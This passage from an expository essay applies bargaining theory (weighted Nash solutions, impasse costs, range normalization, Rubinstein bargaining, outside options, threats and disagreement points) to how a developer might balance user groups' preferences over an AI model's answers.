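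Even very accurate weights can fail to locate the outcome if the frontier is nearly straight. Steinerberger (2026), in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, measured how far apart two bargaining rules can be. He scaled every two-party problem so that failing to agree is worth 0 and each party's best outcome is worth 1, then looked for the problem in which the rules' choices differ most. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are never more than 0.37 apart, but the Nash solution and the maximum of the sum can be almost 0.71 apart. The gap approaches 0.71 on a straight frontier from (0, 1) to (1, ε) as ε shrinks.

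With ε = 0.01, the sum is largest at (1, 0.01), while the Nash solution is about (0.51, 0.50). Adding an impasse cost of 10 for each party, ten times what is at stake in the choice of agreement, only moves the Nash solution to about (0.56, 0.45). The exact welfare weights there are within 1% of being equal, but an equally weighted sum would still give the second party almost nothing. The two rules don't choose the same agreement until the impasse cost reaches 98.

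The two solutions coincide at a finite cost because the limiting outcome lies at a corner or endpoint. When the groups divide 100 conversations with equal exponents and impasse costs of t and 2t, group A gets 50 + t/2 conversations until it has all 100, which happens at t = 100. *On the implementation of the L-Nash bargaining solution in two-person bargaining games* (2008) establishes finite bounds of this kind for certain two-person problems. The L-Nash solution is the limiting solution described above, which Forgó first defined in 1983. Where such a bound exists, any procedure that leads to the Nash solution with a finite disagreement point can also produce the limiting outcome.

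If the frontier is strongly curved, we may be able to fix the weights in advance when impasse costs are ten or twenty times the stakes, but maximizing the Nash product directly is safer if the frontier is nearly straight.

### What the unit measures

Dividing a utility by an impasse cost solves the problem of arbitrary units. If group A's utility is measured in units a hundred times smaller, its payoffs and its impasse cost both become a hundred times larger, so uₐ/cₐ, its payoff divided by its impasse cost, stays the same. Adding a constant to a party's utility doesn't change its impasse cost. The weighted sum therefore ranks agreements the same way whatever units and zero points the utilities use.

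The ratio also corresponds to the risk of impasse that someone would accept for her ideal policy, which a developer could ask about. The developer could offer a member of group A a choice between the reference agreement for certain and a gamble that gives her ideal policy with probability 1 − p and an impasse with probability p. If the ideal policy is worth u more than the reference and an impasse costs c, she is indifferent when p = u/(u + c). With impasse costs of 100 for group A and 200 for group B, and ideal policies worth 10 more than the reference to each group, members of group A would accept a risk of up to about 9.1% and members of group B up to about 4.8%. When the risks are small, p is close to u/c, so with equal exponents the weighted sum favours policies for which the parties, taken together, would risk the most.

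People may not be able to answer such questions reliably. They would have to distinguish between small probabilities of an outcome they have probably never experienced, such as losing access to a model they use every day. Because the weight is one divided by the impasse cost, someone who underestimates that cost by half gets twice the weight.

Dividing each party's utility by its impasse cost assumes that an impasse is equally bad for everyone, since each party then loses exactly 1 if the reference agreement is replaced by no agreement. As a result, a party counts for less the more it would lose from an impasse. In the running example, both groups value their ideal policies at 10 and bargain with equal exponents, but group B ends up with 4.47 instead of 7.07 because it would lose twice as much if the model were withdrawn. If its members rely on the model for translation or for dealing with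 public services, that dependence reduces their influence over how the model answers questions about a universal basic income.

The same preferences have a more benign description. Halving all of group B's utilities gives both groups an impasse cost of 100, but makes the ideal policy worth only 5 to group B. Group B then suffers as much from an impasse as the other group but cares half as much about the dispute, so a utilitarian would naturally give its preference less influence. Both descriptions imply the same choices between lotteries, so deciding which is right requires the kind of interpersonal comparison that the method was supposed to avoid. Whether the lower weight is fair depends partly on which description is right.

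A developer who thinks that dependence on an agreement should not reduce a party's weight could try to offset that reduction with the exponents. If each exponent is proportional to the party's impasse cost, αᵢ/rᵢ is the same for every party and the welfare weights are equal. With exponents of 1/3 and 2/3 in the running example, the Nash solution approaches (7.07, 7.07) as the impasse costs grow in the same ratio. At costs of 100 and 200, it is about (6.96, 7.18).

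This remedy also removes the method's main advantage, its independence from the units of utility, because exponents proportional to impasse costs depend on those units. If someone records group A's utility in units a hundred times smaller, A's impasse cost and exponent grow relative to group B's, and the outcome changes. The result is an equally weighted sum of the recorded utilities, which makes sense only if they already share a common unit of the sort Harsanyi had in mind.

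### Using the range as the unit instead

A better-known way to make utilities comparable is to rescale each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility to run from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) named the rule that adds these rescaled utilities and gave it an axiomatic basis.

Dhillon and Mertens weaken the axioms of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. They mainly change independence of irrelevant alternatives, Arrow's condition that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. Their version lets the group's ranking also depend on how strongly people prefer one option to the other. They justify this in their abstract by pointing out that we have to see how each person ranks two options against others to judge whose preference between the two is stronger. An impasse cost uses the same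 idea, with no agreement as the additional option.

*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2023) applies relative utilitarianism to bargaining by setting each party's disagreement payoff to 0 and the payoff from its best feasible outcome to 1. The rule maximizes the sum of gᵢ/mᵢ, where gᵢ is party i's gain and mᵢ is its largest possible gain. A weighted version maximizes the sum of μᵢgᵢ/mᵢ, where μᵢ represents party i's bargaining power. The resulting welfare weight, μᵢ/mᵢ, has the same form as exponent divided by impasse cost, with the largest possible gain in place of the impasse cost.

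Peitler defends the rule by arguing that a group should handle risk as a rational individual does. In particular, if an option is best when randomizing is impossible, it should still be among the best when lotteries become available. The Nash solution violates this condition because it can rank a coin toss above both of its possible outcomes.

The proof for two parties resembles Nash's. Suppose a problem has no lotteries and its only efficient outcomes are (1, x) and (x, 1). Equal treatment means that the rule selects both. It must still select both when lotteries are allowed, and a lottery between two equally good outcomes is just as good, so the rule selects the whole line between them, on which u₁ + u₂ = 1 + x. Any other problem with best outcomes of 1 and a largest sum of 1 + x fits inside this one and touches the line. By a weak form of Nash's independence condition, the rule then selects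 the points where the problem touches the line. The condition is weak because it applies only if removing options leaves each party's best outcome unchanged. Removing a best outcome would change the scale and therefore the comparison between the parties.

Like any equally weighted sum, this rule leaves every division on a straight frontier tied. Peitler considers this compatible with fairness because the rule gives both parties equal consideration without requiring equal outcomes. He does not object to breaking the ties with a further principle. The limit of the Nash solution does this by maximizing the weighted sum first and then equalizing only among the tied options.

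Using both ends of the range also keeps the result from depending on framing. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, observes that Nash's axioms lead to different outcomes depending on whether parties describe a negotiation as gains over no agreement or as sacrifices from an ideal. A normalized sum gives the same answer either way, since each party's sacrifice is one minus its gain.

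The difference between range normalization and impasse-cost weighting depends on whether the range includes an impasse, as it does under Peitler's rule. In the running example, the largest possible gains are 10 + t for group A and 10 + 2t for group B. With t = 10, these give weights in the ratio 1.5 to 1 and an outcome of about (8.32, 5.55). With t = 100, the outcome is about (8.86, 4.64), and as t grows it approaches (8.94, 4.47), the outcome under impasse-cost weights. Once an impasse is very costly, it accounts for nearly all of each party's range, so Peitler's rule, like impasse-cost weighting, gives less weight to whichever party would lose more from an impasse.

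If the range covers only the policies under discussion, impasse costs have no effect on the weights. Both groups' utilities run from 0 to 10, so maximizing the sum gives (7.07, 7.07) however much either group would lose from withdrawal. The weights depend on the best and worst policies on the list, and adding a policy can change them. If someone proposes a policy worth 20 to group B and nothing to group A, group B's range doubles, its weight halves, and the choice moves from (7.07, 7.07) to (8.94, 4.47). The new policy isn't chosen, but adding it to the list leaves group B worse off.

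Impasse-cost weights have the opposite problem because they count a party's extreme preferences in full, whereas range normalization limits their influence on the outcome. If each group loses 1,000 from withdrawal, the weights are equal with or without the new policy. The weighted sum then selects that policy, which leaves group A with nothing beyond the reference agreement. A developer who normalizes over a published list of candidate policies should expect disputes about what belongs on the list, while one who uses impasse-cost weights should expect disputes about what happens if nobody agrees.

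Normalizing over a list of outcomes can also leave a party worse off than with no compromise. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which studies compromise between agents with different values who cannot communicate, gives an example with four possible outcomes. Both parties get 0 without a compromise, and another outcome gives them −1 and 3. Treutlein normalizes by variance instead of range, but the parties' utilities have the same variance and the same range across the four outcomes. Either normalized sum therefore selects the outcome with −1 and 3, which the first party has no reason to accept.

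Peitler's rule avoids this by considering only agreements that leave every party at least as well off as no agreement. Impasse-cost weights also avoid it as long as every agreement under discussion is better for everyone than an impasse. That condition fails in Treutlein's example because the first party loses nothing if there is no compromise.

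## How negotiation procedures set the bargaining exponents

In the weight αᵢ/rᵢ, the impasse cost rᵢ is a fact about the party, but nothing so far determines the exponent αᵢ, so somebody has to pick it. Nearly any efficient agreement is a weighted Nash solution for some exponents, so a developer who can pick them freely can justify almost any such agreement. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Bargaining via Weber's law*, call the weighted solution meaningless without a mechanism for assigning the weights.

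Economists usually look for that mechanism in the negotiation itself. They write down rules for who makes offers and what happens after a refusal, work out how rational parties would play, and check whether the result maximizes some weighted product of gains. If it does, the exponents follow from features of the procedure. Nash proposed this programme in 1953. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, say that the programme aims to predict what bargainers will agree to and has only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement would be.

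### Group size

Kalai's replication argument derives the exponents from the number of people on each side, so three identical people facing one opponent get an exponent of 3/4. Kalai also showed that the weighted Nash solutions for two parties are exactly those that arise from equally weighted bargains among copies of the parties. For instance, exponents of 0.64 and 0.36 correspond to 16 members of group A bargaining with nine members of group B.

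The argument treats every copy as a separate bargainer whose consent the others need. If the 16 send one delegate and the nine send another, the two delegates bargain as equals and the exponents go back to 0.5 each. Groups can therefore gain by staying divided. If three organizations bargain over the 100 conversations and two of them want the same thing, those two secure 67 conversations as separate parties but only 50 if they merge.

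The axioms take the list of parties as given. A developer may well be right to count people instead of organizations, but that choice is a judgement about fairness, which replication only converts into exponents.

### The cost of delay

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 alternating-offers model, the exponents come from the parties' patience instead. Two parties have one unit to divide. Party 1 proposes a division, and party 2 either accepts it or makes a counteroffer one period later. Offers can alternate forever, in which case both parties get nothing. Each period of delay multiplies the value of a share to party i by a discount factor δᵢ, which is less than 1.

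If parties could bind themselves to any demand, almost any division could be an equilibrium, since the best reply to someone who will never take less than 80% is to settle for 20%. Rubinstein therefore counted only threats that a party would want to carry out when the time came. (Game theorists call the result a subgame-perfect equilibrium.) This leaves exactly one outcome:

1. Let x be the share that party 1 claims when it proposes, and y the share that party 2 offers party 1 when party 2 proposes.
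2. Party 2 offers just enough that party 1 would not rather wait a period and get x, so y = δ₁x.
3. Party 1 does the same for party 2, so 1 − x = δ₂(1 − y).
4. Solving the two equations gives x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

Suppose party 1 discounts the future at 5% a year and party 2 at 10%. If they make one offer a year, party 1 gets about 68% when it proposes first and 65% when party 2 does. As offers become more frequent, the advantage of going first disappears and party 1's share approaches ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the discount rates. Here that is two thirds, so the more patient party gets the larger share. The parties agree on the first offer because it already accounts for what they would lose by waiting.

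Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected this game to Nash's solution. Each party's payoff from the other's proposal is its payoff from its own proposal, discounted by one period. If we raise each payoff to the power 1/ρᵢ, one period's discounting shrinks it by the same percentage for both parties, so the weighted product of the payoffs is the same at both proposals. The proposals lie on either side of the point where that product is largest, and they converge to it as the interval between offers shrinks.

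The exponents are therefore proportional to 1/ρᵢ, which gives 2/3 and 1/3 here. If refusal is worth zero to both groups, these exponents move the outcome on the quarter-circle from (7.07, 7.07) to about (8.16, 5.77).

The 1986 paper also models parties who don't mind waiting but fear that the talks will collapse. Each refusal carries the same small probability of ending the negotiation for both, so the exponents are equal and differences in patience have no effect. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues includes both impatience and the risk of collapse. If talks collapse at a rate of λ a year, the exponents are proportional to 1/(λ + ρᵢ). For discount rates ρᵢ of 5% and 10%, they are 0.67 and 0.33 with no risk of collapse, 0.55 and 0.45 if talks would collapse after five years on average, and 0.51 and 0.49 if they would collapse after one.

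### Limits of the patience argument

Discount rates determine the exponents only after we choose utility functions. If a party values a share x received after t years at x·e^(−0.05t), we can square that expression to get x²·e^(−0.10t) without changing how the party ranks dated shares. With the squared expression, both parties discount at 10%, so their exponents are equal. The Nash product is then x²(1 − x), which is still largest at x = 2/3.

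The procedure determines the division, but the same division can result from unequal exponents or from differently shaped utility functions. Binmore and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exponents. Choices between lotteries can distinguish the two explanations because they determine each party's utility function, apart from its unit and zero. A developer who estimates discount rates in one survey and utilities in another could easily combine two incompatible descriptions.

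The form of the delay cost also matters. If each party pays a fixed fee per round instead of losing a percentage, the party with the lower fee takes everything when it proposes first, even if its fee is only a penny lower. When the other party proposes first, the party with the lower fee takes everything except an amount equal to its own fee.

The model also assumes that the parties can adjust a division as finely as they like. If they can only split a dollar into whole cents, and each round of delay reduces its value to both by the same fraction, less than 1%, every division is an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues think a model with such coarse choices is usually not the right one, but it may suit a developer with a short list of candidate policies.

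With more than two parties, the prediction can fail completely. In an example by Avner Shaked, three parties take turns proposing how to divide a unit, and everyone must consent. If one period's delay reduces the unit's value by no more than half, any division can be an equilibrium, including one that gives a single party everything. The result is unique if the parties' strategies ignore the history of the talks. The shares are then in the proportions 1 : δ : δ², where δ is the fraction of the value left after one period's delay, and they are almost equal when δ is close to 1. Binmore and colleagues find this restriction on strategies hard to justify even in the two-party game, because it would mean that after someone has demanded 60% in every round, the other party still expects an offer of 50% in the next.

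Other procedures produce other exponents. Robles (2003), in *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences*, studied a population in which conventions for dividing things evolve, and found that a party's discount factor acts as its bargaining weight. Taken at face value, this finding would give exponents of about 0.51 and 0.49 for annual discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, far from Rubinstein's 2/3 and 1/3. Robles does recover Rubinstein's division in a limiting case.

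Anbarci and Sun trace unequal exponents to a 1972 paper by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. The exponents have a different meaning in that paper, where each party is unsure of the other's preferences. Each type a party might be has its own factor in the product, and the exponent is the probability that the other party assigns to that type.

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan start from Weber's law, the finding in psychophysics that people notice a change in a weight or a sound only if it exceeds some fixed percentage. They assume that bargainer i likewise tolerates losing up to a fraction kᵢ of the gain it proposed for itself. When both fractions are small, the exponents are k₂/(k₁ + k₂) and k₁/(k₁ + k₂), so tolerances of 1% and 3% give 0.75 and 0.25. Their equations for the two proposals match Rubinstein's, with 1 − kᵢ replacing the discount factor. Whoever gives up a smaller percentage per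 round gets the larger exponent, whether from patience or sensitivity to losses. Weber's law is well supported for weight and loudness, but applying it to utility in bargaining is an assumption.

### Impasse, breakdown and outside options

"No agreement" can mean several things, and they affect a bargain differently. In the running example, the model might refuse contested questions for as long as the groups keep arguing, which gives each group an *impasse payoff*. Some outside event, such as the developer cancelling the product, might end the talks and leave each group with a *breakdown payoff*. Or one group might walk away and use a competitor's model, which is an *outside option*. (Parties may also try to change these payoffs by making threats.)

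Suppose two equally patient parties have one unit to divide. Until they agree, party 1 receives the equivalent of 0.4 and party 2 receives nothing, so their disagreement payoffs are 0.4 and 0. They split the remaining 0.6 equally, and party 1 gets 0.7 in total.

If the 0.4 is instead an outside option, party 1 gets 0.5, the same as if it had no option. Party 2 has no reason to believe a threat to leave, because leaving would give party 1 only 0.4, while continued bargaining would give it about 0.5. If the option were worth 0.6, party 2 would have to match it, and party 1 would get exactly 0.6. The option only sets a minimum for party 1's share.

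A party's breakdown payoff matters more when the risk of breakdown is higher. In the formula of Binmore and colleagues, party i's disagreement payoff is λbᵢ/(λ + ρᵢ), where bᵢ is its breakdown payoff and the impasse itself is worth zero. If both parties discount at 5%, the talks would last five years on average before breaking down, and party 1 would get 0.4 after a breakdown, then party 1's disagreement payoff is 0.32 and its share is 0.66.

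This distinction changes the earlier result in which the model fell back on a bare list of sources, worth 6 to group B and nothing to group A. The Nash solution moved to (4.88, 8.73), and group B's welfare weight rose to 0.64. That result is correct if the model supplies the list for as long as the groups disagree. If group B can get something worth 6 only by leaving for another product, the outcome stays at (7.07, 7.07) with equal weights, because group B already gets more than 6.

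If group B had an outside option worth 8, the outcome would move to (6, 8). With equal exponents and gains of 6 and 8, the formula for converting exponents to welfare weights gives 0.57 for group A and 0.43 for group B. These weights select (6, 8) only if the developer also requires that group B get at least 8. Without that constraint, maximizing the weighted sum would select (8, 6), which group B would reject, and selecting (6, 8) would require weights of 0.43 for group A and 0.57 for group B.

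The outside-option principle depends on when a party can leave. Binmore and colleagues assume that a party must hear and refuse an offer before it walks out, so the other side always has a last chance to offer better terms. Shaked studied negotiations in which a party can leave right after the other side refuses its offer, for example by hanging up the telephone. He found several equilibria, and in some of them the other side believes a threat that the offer is final. Binmore and colleagues also find it worrying that Harsanyi and Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options in a related model.

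### Threats by coalitions

With three or more parties, some of them might leave together and make their own agreement. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend Nash's axioms to this case. Their solution maximizes the weighted product of gains over individual disagreement payoffs, but only among agreements that no coalition would block. A coalition blocks an agreement if, on its own, it could make all of its members strictly better off. The payoffs available to coalitions therefore limit which agreements are possible without changing how gains are measured.

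For example, suppose groups A, B and C are dividing 100 conversations with equal exponents and disagreement payoffs of zero. Each gets 33.3. If A and B could leave together and secure 60 between them, to share as they like, nothing would change, because they already get 66.7 together. If they could secure 80, A and B would get 40 each and C would get 20. Individual disagreement payoffs have a stronger effect. If A and B each had a disagreement payoff of 30, also totaling 60, they would get 43.3 each and C would get 13.3.

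This result rests on one unfamiliar axiom. If two outcomes tie, then for either one there must be some way to scale up everyone's payoffs, with the threats unchanged, that keeps it among the chosen outcomes. Vohra and Ray consider this natural and weak. They also construct a rule that does subtract a measure of what coalitions could get and satisfies all their other axioms, so anyone who thinks coalition strength should count directly can reject this axiom.

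Sometimes no exponents can produce an agreement that everyone will accept. In one example, three countries each pay for pollution control that benefits all of them. If the countries are identical, full cooperation is worth 3.46 to each on average. A country that leaves while the other two keep cooperating gets 3.50, so no way of dividing the total gives all three countries enough to make them stay.

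### Exponents computed from disagreement payoffs

When a US court sets a reasonable royalty for patent infringement, it may imagine the licence that the patent holder and the infringer would have negotiated. Experts have used the Nash solution for this, but in the *VirnetX* case a federal appeals court objected to the starting assumption of equal bargaining power. In response, *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty II* (Kryskowski and Kryskowski, 2024) proposes calculating the exponent from the facts of the case.

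They measure everything as a fraction of the profit at stake. The patent holder's share is d₁ + α(1 − d₁ − d₂), where α is its exponent and d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs. To find α, they rate each side's bargaining strength from 0 to 1, once as that side sees itself and once as the other side sees it. The exponent is 1/2 plus a quarter of the difference between the patent holder's two ratings and the infringer's two. In what they call Case 1, every rating equals the disagreement payoff of the side it describes, so

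α = 1/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

The algebra is correct, but this exponent equals the share the patent holder would get from an ordinary Nash bargain with equal exponents. Kryskowski and Kryskowski note the equivalence and regard Case 1 as intuitive. In effect, the method uses the result of one bargain as the exponent in another. With d₁ = 0.4 and d₂ = 0, the ordinary bargain gives the patent holder 0.7. Case 1 uses 0.7 as the exponent and then adds the disagreement payoff again, for a share of 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.82.

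When both sides' disagreement payoffs are zero, the double counting exactly doubles the effect of a small improvement in the patent holder's disagreement payoff. Such an improvement raises the patent holder's share by half its amount under equal exponents and by the full amount under Case 1, where half of the increase comes through the subtraction and half through the exponent.

Case 2 sets α = d₁/(d₁ + d₂), which makes the patent holder's share equal to α. If the disagreement payoffs are 0.02 and 0.01, the patent holder gets two thirds of the profit, although 97% of that profit exists only because of the agreement. If d₂ is zero, any positive d₁ gives the patent holder all of the profit.

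| How party 1's payoff of 0.4 enters | Party 1's share |
|---|---|
| Outside option, equal exponents | 0.50 |
| Disagreement payoff, equal exponents | 0.70 |
| Disagreement payoff, Case 1 exponent | 0.82 |
| Disagreement payoff, Case 2 exponent | 1.00 |

Kryskowski and Kryskowski defend Case 2 by treating disagreement payoffs as a proxy for patience. This is partly right, because a company with other income can wait longer for a deal. But patience is separate from the disagreement payoff, so an expert could estimate it from something like the company's borrowing costs and count the disagreement payoff only once.

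The method also needs a quantity with a common unit and a natural zero, such as money, and utilities have neither. Adding a constant to a group's utility leaves its preferences unchanged but would change its exponent under either formula. A developer therefore could not use the formulas for groups of users without first solving the problem of comparing utilities between groups, which Nash's solution avoids.

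### Inferring exponents from observed bargains

Another option is to infer exponents from past agreements. Qin, Tan and Wong (2023), in *On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions*, show that they can be recovered from the solutions of simple problems. When parties divide one unit of utility and get nothing if they disagree, their shares are the exponents. (The paper also covers non-convex feasible sets, where several outcomes can tie. A second weighted product with different exponents then breaks the tie, and those exponents can be recovered from further simple problems.) On a curved frontier, the slope at the agreement gives the welfare weights, which the earlier formula converts back into exponents.

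To infer the exponents accurately from an agreement, we need to know the disagreement point. On the quarter-circle, an agreement at (8, 6) implies exponents of 0.64 and 0.36 if both groups get zero without an agreement. If we wrongly thought that group B would get 3 in that case, we would infer 0.78 and 0.22. Similarly, a 70/30 split of one unit could mean that party 1 has an exponent of 0.7 and no fallback, or that it has an exponent of 0.5 and either a disagreement payoff of 0.4 or an outside option worth 0.7.

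Further bargains can distinguish these explanations if party 1's alternative improves by a known amount. An improvement of 0.1 would raise party 1's share by 0.03 if the explanation is an exponent of 0.7, by 0.05 if it is the disagreement payoff, and by the full 0.1 if it is the outside option.

Even then, the exponents might not apply to the next bargain. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions* (Nakamura, 2025) characterizes rules in which the exponents depend on the outcome being evaluated. One of these, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, evaluates each outcome using the least favourable exponents, which put all the weight on whichever party has achieved the smallest fraction of its best payoff. If people bargain this way, an exponent inferred from one agreement depends on the options they had at the time.

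## Choosing the disagreement point, and whether it justifies the weights

In a wage negotiation, the disagreement point is largely a matter of fact, because the union and the firm can work out what a strike would cost each of them. But what users of an AI model get if they fail to agree is mostly up to the developer, so a developer that computes a bargain between them also has to choose the disagreement point.

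Philosophers met the same difficulty when they applied bargaining theory to moral uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know which moral theory is true can treat the theories as parties to a negotiation, with exponents equal to her confidence in each. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out, this bargaining is only a metaphor, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen without an agreement. They would select a disagreement point that makes the method give satisfactory answers. That is a sensible way to build a theory, but if we choose the disagreement point for its results, we can't then cite the bargain as our reason for accepting them. (Their tentative conclusion was that the bargaining approach is worse overall than at least one version of maximizing expected moral value, which is a weighted sum.)

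### Five fallbacks for an AI system

A developer could plausibly treat any of the following as the result of failing to agree.

| If the groups don't agree | Who gains weight | Can the developer estimate the payoffs? |
|---|---|---|
| No model is released | People who would miss it least | Roughly, by asking users what they would accept to give it up |
| The current model stays | People who already like the current model | Fairly well, since users know it and can compare it with trial versions |
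| The developer decides alone | People who share the developer's views | Only if the developer commits to a choice in advance |
| Each group builds its own model | Groups with money, data and engineers | Roughly for an organization with a budget, hardly at all for scattered users |
| Each group gets the worst that others could impose | Groups that others can hurt least | Hardly at all, since it depends on things nobody has tried |

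If the disagreement point is releasing no model, the bargain favours people who don't depend on the model, because a party gets less weight the more it would lose without an agreement. People who think no such model should exist prefer the disagreement point to every agreement, so the bargain has no solution unless the developer leaves them out.

The current model is the easiest fallback to measure, but using it lets old decisions influence the new weights. Suppose the current model mostly gives verdicts on contested questions and is worth 7 to group A and 3 to group B. With equal exponents, the Nash solution on the quarter-circle is about (8.46, 5.33), and group A's welfare weight is 0.61. Both groups gain, but group A keeps an advantage that came from the developer's earlier choice.

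If the developer would otherwise decide alone and ship group A's ideal policy, the disagreement point is (10, 0). That point is already on the frontier, so group B gets nothing from the bargain. To avoid taking sides, the developer could use the "random dictator" fallback that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider, a lottery that picks each party's favourite option with a probability equal to its exponent. For groups of users, this can count size twice, because a larger group gets both a higher exponent and a higher disagreement payoff. If group A has three quarters of the users, the exponents are 0.75 and 0.25. The outcome is then (8.66, 5) if the fallback is refusal. If the fallback is the lottery, the disagreement point is (7.5, 2.5) and the outcome is about (9.22, 3.87).

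Groups may not need to bargain if each can run its own model. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that little is lost when each group runs its own AI system, if the system has little effect on outsiders. Disagreement becomes dangerous when one group's system seriously harms others. A group's payoff from its own model is a disagreement payoff only if the group would use that model while bargaining continues. Otherwise it is an outside option, which only sets the minimum the group would accept.

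The worst-case fallback is attractive because almost any agreement improves on it for everyone, but someone can manipulate it by adding terrible options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt define an "anti-utopia point" that gives each party its lowest payoff from any available option. Suppose someone proposes that the model insult group A, which is worth −20 to group A and 0 to group B. Nobody wants this policy, but it moves the anti-utopia point from (0, 0) to (−20, 0) and the Nash solution from (7.07, 7.07) to about (3.66, 9.31). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention a version that uses only options on the Pareto frontier, which would exclude the insulting policy.

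### How far the default can move the outcome

The same choice arises on a larger scale in proposals for how advanced AI should treat everyone's values. In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) addresses people who might want to align artificial general intelligence (AGI) with their own values. Some can't, because other people will build it. Some think doing so would be coercive, or fear a destructive race if everyone tried. John suggests that they support aligning AGI with a process "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". He cites bargaining theory and quadratic voting, in which each additional vote on an issue costs more than the last, as attempts to capture this ideal. Unlike majority rule, Deep Democracy would leave some room for unusual values, and its outcomes would depend on both how many people care about something and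 how much.

The Nash solution achieves only part of this, because it doesn't account for how much someone cares compared with other people. How much room it leaves for unusual values also depends on the disagreement point, which participants in these debates often call the default.

The research organization Rethink Priorities encountered this problem with its Moral Parliament Tool, which simulates delegates with different moral outlooks deciding how to spend a budget and offers Nash bargaining as one method. In a discussion of John's proposal, one of the tool's builders reported that the results were very sensitive to the choice of default and that true bargains could be rare under plausible defaults. The team first used a default in which each delegate spends its own share of the budget. Most outlooks had some project that suited them well, so every delegate preferred this default to any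 adjustment of it. With a neutral zero as the default, the delegates did find compromises, but many of them would have preferred to spend their own share.

The builder also gave an invented example with two outlooks, one concerned with suffering everywhere and the other only with its own locality. Compared with the status quo, one project gives them gains of 2 and 10, and a second gives them 4 and 6. The second project has the larger product, 24 against 20. If the default is instead the worst possible outcome, which is 10,000 units below the status quo for the first outlook and 2 units below it for the second, the gains become 10,002 and 12 for the first project and 10,004 and 8 for the second. The first project then has the larger product, about 120,000 against 80,000.

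The reversal follows from the formula for welfare weights. The first outlook now gains about 10,000 whatever happens, so its weight is around a thousandth of the other's. An outlook on which a catastrophe is immensely bad therefore loses almost all its influence if that catastrophe is the default. The report of sensitivity is one person's impression of one tool, but the arithmetic applies to any Nash bargain.

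A method can also set a disagreement point that nobody deliberately chose. A simple way to implement Deep Democracy would be to have everyone rate outcomes from 1 to 10 and select the outcome with the highest product of ratings. This implicitly sets everyone's disagreement payoff at 0, one point below the lowest possible rating. Suppose two people rate the status quo 6 and 2, a compromise 7 and 6, and a third outcome 5 and 9. The third outcome has the highest product (45, against 42 for the compromise), even though it makes the first person worse off than the status quo. If we subtract the status quo ratings first, the third outcome is ineligible because the first person's gain is negative, and the compromise wins.

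### Threats

So far the parties have taken the disagreement point as given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to parties who can influence it. Each party first declares a threat, which it will carry out if the negotiation fails. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then divide the gains from agreeing. The threats affect this division even if the parties agree and never carry them out.

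Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, describe a simple version, due to Shapley, for parties who can pay each other. Let s be the largest total payoff they can achieve together, and let t₁ and t₂ be what they would get if both carried out their threats. An equal division of the gains gives party 1

t₁ + (s − t₁ − t₂)/2 = s/2 + (t₁ − t₂)/2.

Only the difference between t₁ and t₂ affects the division. Party 1 therefore wants a threat that would leave it as far ahead of party 2 as possible, and party 2 wants the reverse. If carrying out a threat would lower party 1's payoff by five units and party 2's by six, making the threat raises party 1's payoff from the agreement by half a unit.

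Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate this with a game in which party 1 chooses a row and party 2 a column. Each cell lists party 1's payoff, then party 2's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

Nash's solution gives party 1 two units and party 2 one, even though the set of feasible payoffs is symmetric between the parties and each can guarantee itself an average of zero but no more. The best total is 3, so an equal split would give each party 1.5. Party 1 gets more because it can play Top and finish one unit ahead whichever column party 2 picks, and party 2 can't do anything similar.

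With many parties, Kohlberg and Neyman take each coalition that includes a given party and calculate how far ahead of everyone else it could get. The party's share is the average of these leads. In one of their examples, a large number of people can produce something only if a regulator approves, and the regulator's position is worth 25% of total output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are worth 42% combined, but if either one's approval is enough, the combined figure falls to 8.5%. An expected penalty of half the lost output for blocking approval without good reason also reduces the value of the single regulator's position, to only about 6%.

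These figures measure how tempting it is to extract side payments, and Kohlberg and Neyman suggest using them to study legal rules that would reduce that temptation. The figures also apply to anyone whose consent a shared AI system needs. For example, a company that controls the system's data centres could claim a large share of the benefits just for not switching them off.

A developer that lets groups declare their own fallbacks invites threats of this kind. Suppose refusal is the original fallback, and group B announces that it will respond to an impasse with a disruptive campaign, which would lower B's utility by one unit and group A's by four. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−4, −1), and the Nash solution from (7.07, 7.07) to about (6.41, 7.68).

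The obvious remedy, ignoring threats, requires a way to recognize them. *Gains from trade*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the default distinguishes a threat from an offer, since a credible threat makes the status quo worse and a credible offer improves it. The post leaves open how to establish the default. In the example, the developer would have to decide that refusal without the campaign is the proper fallback before classifying the campaign as a threat.

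### Misreporting

Even when the fallback is fixed, a developer mostly learns its value by asking people who have reasons to exaggerate. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units with equal exponents, and both would actually get nothing without an agreement. If both tell the truth, they get 50 each. If party 1 claims a disagreement payoff of 20, it gets that 20 plus half of the remaining 80, for a total of 60.

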